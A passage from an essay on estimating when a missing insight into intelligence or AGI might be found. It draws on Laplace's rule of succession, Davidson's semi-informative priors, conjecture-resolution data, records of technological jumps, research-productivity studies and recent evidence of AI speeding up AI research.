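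Big insights are also so few that their rate can seem to change by chance. If a field had six over two decades at a constant rate, there would be about a one-in-three chance that four or more came in the first decade, which would look like the rate had at least halved. With 30 insights, the chance that 20 or more came in the first decade would be only about 5%. The list of known insights discussed earlier had between four and a dozen entries for the whole history of AI, so a plot of big insights per year would be too noisy to settle the commenters' argument.

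### Reasoning from years without success

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on every day so far. His rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next trial as

$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{trials}+2}.$$

This is the same as pretending to have seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. It follows from assuming that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

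For AGI, each year of research can count as a trial. After $n$ years without success, the chance of another failure next year is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, the chance for the year after that is $(n+2)/(n+3)$, and so on. Most terms cancel when we multiply these together, so the chance of success within the next $m$ years is $m/(n+m+1)$. AI research began as a field in 1956, so after 70 years without success, the chance for the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

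Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), rejected this figure because the rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success within the first ten years becomes 99%.

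Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability of $1/X$, chosen by looking at how long similar projects have taken. After $n$ empty years, the chance for the next year is $1/(X+n)$, and the chance of success within $m$ more years is

$$\frac{m}{X+n+m-1}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case where $X$ is 2. Davidson preferred values of $X$ between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as his best guess. Changing the unit from years to months requires lowering the first-trial probability to match, so the choice of unit no longer matters much.

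The method also needs a number for how firmly someone holds their starting estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that, with Davidson's usual setting, a starting estimate of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after 100 years without success. For someone ten times as firm, it falls only to 1 in 110. In the long run, the firmness setting plays the same role as $a$ in the Pareto distribution. Davidson thought values between 0.5 and 1 were reasonable, so a quarter, which roughly reproduces the Median Group's result, would be rather low by his standards.

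Davidson was estimating when AGI would arrive, and everyone agrees that AGI is possible, but a missing insight into intelligence may not exist. The table applies his formula to such an insight, given 70 years without finding one. The last column assumes a 50% chance, as of 1956, that the insight existed.

| Chance of finding it in the first year, if it exists | Chance that 70 years would have found it | Chance of finding it in the next ten years, if it exists | The same, with even odds in 1956 that it exists |
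|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 41% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 1 in 300 | 19% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The second column is the detection probability $d$. Someone who expected the insight to be very easy to find has the highest estimate for the next decade if they assume it exists, but the lowest if they allow that it might not, because 70 years without finding it are then strong evidence that there is nothing to find. Someone who expected a hard search has learned much less from those 70 years. These numbers illustrate the disagreement between the LessWrong commenter and Byrnes, which depends mostly on how hard they thought the problem was before anyone started.

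Davidson concluded that the past failure to build AGI is only weak evidence against building it soon. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, then 70 years without success lower it only to 1 in 370, because decades of failure are unsurprising in a project expected to take centuries. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that the failure up to 2020 tends to rule out giving AGI more than a 15% chance by 2036, but can't justify giving it less than 5%. Going lower requires believing that AGI was extremely hard to begin with, or having evidence that his method leaves out.

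### Counting effort instead of years

Only a handful of laboratories did AI research in 1960, so it seems wrong to count that year the same as 2026. Davidson therefore also tried defining trials by effort. The number of researchers in a typical scientific field grows by about 4% a year, so he counted each 4% of growth as one trial. According to his preferred source, AI research had been growing by 11% a year, which made each year count as 2.75 trials.

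Suppose the field grew by 4% a year for its first 50 years and by 11% a year for the last 20. The 70 years without success then count as 105 failed trials, and the next ten years contain 27.5 more trials. If the first-trial probability is 1 in 300, the chance of success in the next decade rises from 2.6% to 6.4%. The extra effort makes the past failure stronger evidence against success, but it increases the number of future trials by a larger proportion than the number of past ones.

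Davidson did the same with compute, counting each 20% increase in the amount used for the largest AI systems as an ordinary year. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers and 15% when he counted compute. At the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, each year now counts as nearly eight trials. But ten years at that rate would take more than a million times as much compute, so the growth, and the extra trials it provides, must end at some point.

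The estimate also depends on the start date. Davidson tried 2000, roughly when someone with a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thought a brain might use. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, this raised the estimate for 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. Someone could also start the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then. All the years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials when Davidson weighted each year by how fast technology was improving, because technology changed very slowly for most of that time.

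A late start date makes sense for an insight that needs a lot of compute. If researchers could first have tested Byrnes's missing algorithm in about 2012, the search has gone 14 years without success. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 100, that gives an 8.1% chance of finding it in the next decade, compared with 5.6% if the search began in 1956.

One objection is that research isn't a series of independent tries, because each result builds on earlier ones. Davidson tested models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. Success was much less likely in the early years, but after a few decades the yearly chance was within a factor of two of the chance in his simpler model. The estimates end up close because someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for there being only one.

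The more serious flaw is that Davidson deliberately left out the evidence from language models. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. This was a useful exercise in 2021, but in 2026 it leaves out most of what anyone knows about the subject.

Even the assumption of zero successes fits AGI better than it fits insights, because people have already found several big insights. Seven of the eight listed earlier date from 1936 or later. With seven successes in 90 years, Laplace's rule gives an 8/92, or about 9%, chance of another each year, and a 58% chance of at least one in the next ten years. Counting from 1936, the year of Turing's discovery, makes this rate slightly too high, and a stricter list would lower it. Still, another insight as big as attention is far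 more likely in the next decade than the particular insight that completes AGI. Forecasters who talk about "the next breakthrough" don't always make clear which of the two they mean.

### How long conjectures stay open

Davidson chose his first-trial probability by looking at four groups of comparable cases. He put the most trust in the group of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 such achievements, which took a median of 75 years, but recognised that a list of famous successes leaves out the failures. Depending on how he allowed for those failures, his estimate of the first-year chance from this group ranged from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50.

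Of his comparisons, he trusted mathematical conjectures least, because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. But they may be the best comparison for a missing insight, because a conjecture is a definite question that able people work on for years, and the answer sometimes depends on one new idea.

The data came from AI Impacts. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled, and updated the list in 2020. AI Impacts analyzed the data with a method from medical statistics, because an average of the solution times would have left out the conjectures that were still open, which tend to be the hard ones. For each age, it calculated what share of the conjectures still open at that age were settled next. A conjecture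 that has been open for 80 years therefore counts as 80 years without a solution, even though nobody knows when it will be settled.

The result fitted a curve in which mathematicians resolve half the open conjectures every 117 years. Each conjecture then has a chance of about 1 in 170 of being resolved in a given year, or 6% per decade. On this curve, a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. This is odd, because mathematicians should resolve the easy conjectures first, so the older ones still open should be harder and have a lower rate. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians made up for the added difficulty.

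Bergal warns that these are the conjectures people remember. Hard problems become famous because they are hard, which makes solutions look slower than they usually are. But people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make solutions look faster. Few conjectures are old enough to provide much data on the far end of the curve.

The fit is also out of date. With 30 famous problems open and a yearly chance of 1 in 170 for each, mathematicians should settle one about every six years, but AI helped settle several in 2026 alone. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by its Astra model, three of which solved problems posed by Erdős. The old rate held for centuries of human work, so it is a poor guide to a decade in which machines do much of the searching.

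### How rarely technologies jump

AI Impacts also looked for cases where a technology suddenly got far ahead of its trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, which puts it 95 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its past rate of progress, including the first great pyramid in Egypt, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop flight across it, and nuclear weapons. Another five clearly put a trend between ten and 100 years ahead. AI Impacts had earlier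 verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, so the fuller search roughly tripled the count.

On average, each trend had about one chance in a thousand per year of a clear jump of a century or more. At that rate, a single measure of AI progress would have about a 1% chance of such a jump in the next decade, and 20 unrelated measures would together have about one jump every 50 years. The true rate is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Katja Grace, who led the project, concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

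However, few of these jumps came from a big, simple insight. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, could shoot a shell about 25 miles high, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was around one mile. Grace suggests that this had been possible for some time but nobody had wanted to do it, since the gun was inaccurate and its shells were small. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, was built mostly because one famous engineer thought it was a good idea, and it lost money for years.

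Other jumps came when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when they could first fly that far without stopping. They were then about four times as fast as the fastest ships. Something similar could happen in AI if a system improves gradually at every part of a job but can't do the job at all until it masters the last part.

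The jumps that look most like insights are nuclear weapons, which depended on the discovery of fission, and a superconductor found in 1987. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out any that worked at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1986 two researchers tried an unexpected kind of ceramic and found one that worked at around that limit. The next year, a related material worked at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. The record temperature had been rising by 0.4 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

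Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change of pace, and in 14 of those, the change came with a jump. Grace treats this as a rough observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

A big insight can also arrive without a jump in performance. AlexNet changed how nearly everyone in computer vision worked, yet it was only a few years ahead of the previous trend in the photo-labelling contest it won. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a gain in 2008 equal to four years of usual progress stands out on a graph of their performance. So we can't use the rate of jumps as the rate of big insights. It only measures how often an advance takes everyone by surprise.

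The weakness of every such comparison is the choice of cases. Davidson's reviewers suggested several other groups, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Someone who thinks AGI belongs with these will start with a much lower estimate of its chance of success than someone who compares it with antibiotics. The data can't settle which comparison is right, because the choice depends on what kind of thing people think intelligence is, and the data were supposed to help resolve that disagreement.

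### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Economists ask how much progress a given amount of research produces. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity across the US economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

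Jones had described this kind of pattern with a simple model in 1995. Let $A$ be the level of technology and $L$ the number of researchers. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L A^{\phi},$$

where $\delta$ is a constant and $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If $\phi$ is positive, they make research easier. If it is negative, the remaining ideas are harder to reach. Through much of the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant percentage rate. This fits the model only if $\phi$ is less than 1, so that more and more researchers are needed for each further percentage gain.

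Davidson used this model to justify counting effort in percentages. If $R$ is the total number of researcher-years so far, the model implies that $A$ is proportional to $R^{1/(1-\phi)}$. A 1% increase in $R$ therefore raises technology by the same percentage whether the field has had a thousand researcher-years or a million. Davidson also assumes that each 1% gain in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in effort does too. Davidson acknowledges that this assumption is a guess, and it wouldn't hold if AGI depended on one idea that has little to do with the general level of AI.

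Research productivity can fall without discoveries becoming rarer. If productivity in AI research fell by 5% a year, as in the economy as a whole, while the number of researchers grew by 11%, the rate of progress would still rise by about 5% a year. But progress would slow down once the field stopped growing so fast. So claims that "ideas are getting harder to find" don't show that few big insights are left.

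Bloom and colleagues also measured growth rather than the number of discoveries. Their figures would look the same if researchers made as many discoveries as before but each added less to growth, or if they made fewer discoveries of the same size. Only the second case would mean that big insights have become rarer.

*Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, 2023) tries to measure the importance of individual discoveries. It scores 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from −1 to 1. The score is based on the expectation that later authors will cite a paper without its sources if it made earlier work obsolete, and will cite both if it only added to that work. Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, four cite it along with its sources, and ten cite only the sources. The score is $(6-4)/20$, or 0.1.

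The average disruption score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and many people took this as proof that science was slowing down. But the study that measured this decline also found that the number of highly disruptive papers each year had stayed roughly constant. The average fell because the number of less disruptive papers grew so much. The yearly number matters more than the average for estimating how often field-changing discoveries occur.

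Critics have since questioned both findings. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) pointed out that a paper with no recorded sources gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it, because the database can't show that the citing paper also cites those sources. Such gaps are more common in the records of older papers, and most of the decline disappeared when Holst and colleagues removed the papers with no recorded sources. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen et al., 2024) offered another explanation. Authors now cite many more papers than they used to, so they are more likely to cite a paper's sources along with it, which lowers its score even if it is just as original as an older paper.

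Park and colleagues have replied that the average still declines when they leave out or adjust for papers without recorded sources. That dispute may continue, but missing sources also weaken the reassuring result, because papers without them all land at the very top of the scale, where the highly disruptive ones are. Until someone recounts the highly disruptive papers with clean data, we can't use the score to determine whether big discoveries have become more or less frequent.

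Of these approaches, measuring research productivity has the best data but addresses the question least directly. The data show convincingly that mature fields need more effort for each percentage gain, but not whether AI is a mature field or one where a new idea could make gains easier again, as the new ceramics did for superconductors.

### What AI researchers change

All these estimates are based on research done by people. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published assessment, so outsiders can't check it in detail.

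In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The two results may both be right, since the laboratories use different models and measure progress differently. Google DeepMind's position also seems to have shifted. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said in an interview that The News International published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

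Neither measurement tracks big insights. A laboratory could double its speed without getting closer to a new principle if it made small improvements twice as fast, like those that agents used to break records in the NanoGPT speedrun. Claude's discovery of the 3SUM algorithm is better evidence that AI can find ideas people have missed, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

Davidson's formula shows what to expect if AI does speed up the search for insights. The table is for an insight that, as of 1956, had a 50% chance of existing and, if it existed, a 1 in 300 chance of being found in the first year. After 70 years without finding it, the chance that it exists is 45%.

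| Speed of the search over the next ten years | Chance of finding the insight | Chance that it exists if nobody has found it by then |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.2% | 44% |
| Twice as fast | 2.3% | 43% |
| Ten times as fast | 10% | 39% |
| A hundred times as fast | 33% | 18% |

A twofold speedup in the search, like the one METR found for progress at Anthropic, would make little difference over ten years. A hundredfold speedup would make a discovery fairly likely, and ten more years without one would then be much stronger evidence that there is nothing to find.

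The table counts a hundred times as much searching as a hundred times as many separate attempts, which is too many. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas and blind spots, so a thousand agents may be closer to one school of thought than to a thousand independent researchers. They have also learned mostly from what people have written, and may look first where people have already looked. Even a very large search of this kind could miss an insight that everyone missed because the field was looking in the wrong place.

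The cost of experiments also limits the search. AI agents can suggest ideas and run small tests cheaply, but testing a scale-dependent idea may take a training run that costs millions of dollars. If compute for large runs grows much more slowly than the supply of ideas, most ideas will never get a proper test, and failing to find one that works will be weak evidence about those that nobody tried at scale.

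Finally, to estimate the discovery rate, outsiders need to know what AI models have tried, including what failed. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says that AI models are very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, but that their successes are scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures". If a laboratory tests 10,000 new learning rules and none of them works, it may publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell that anyone looked.
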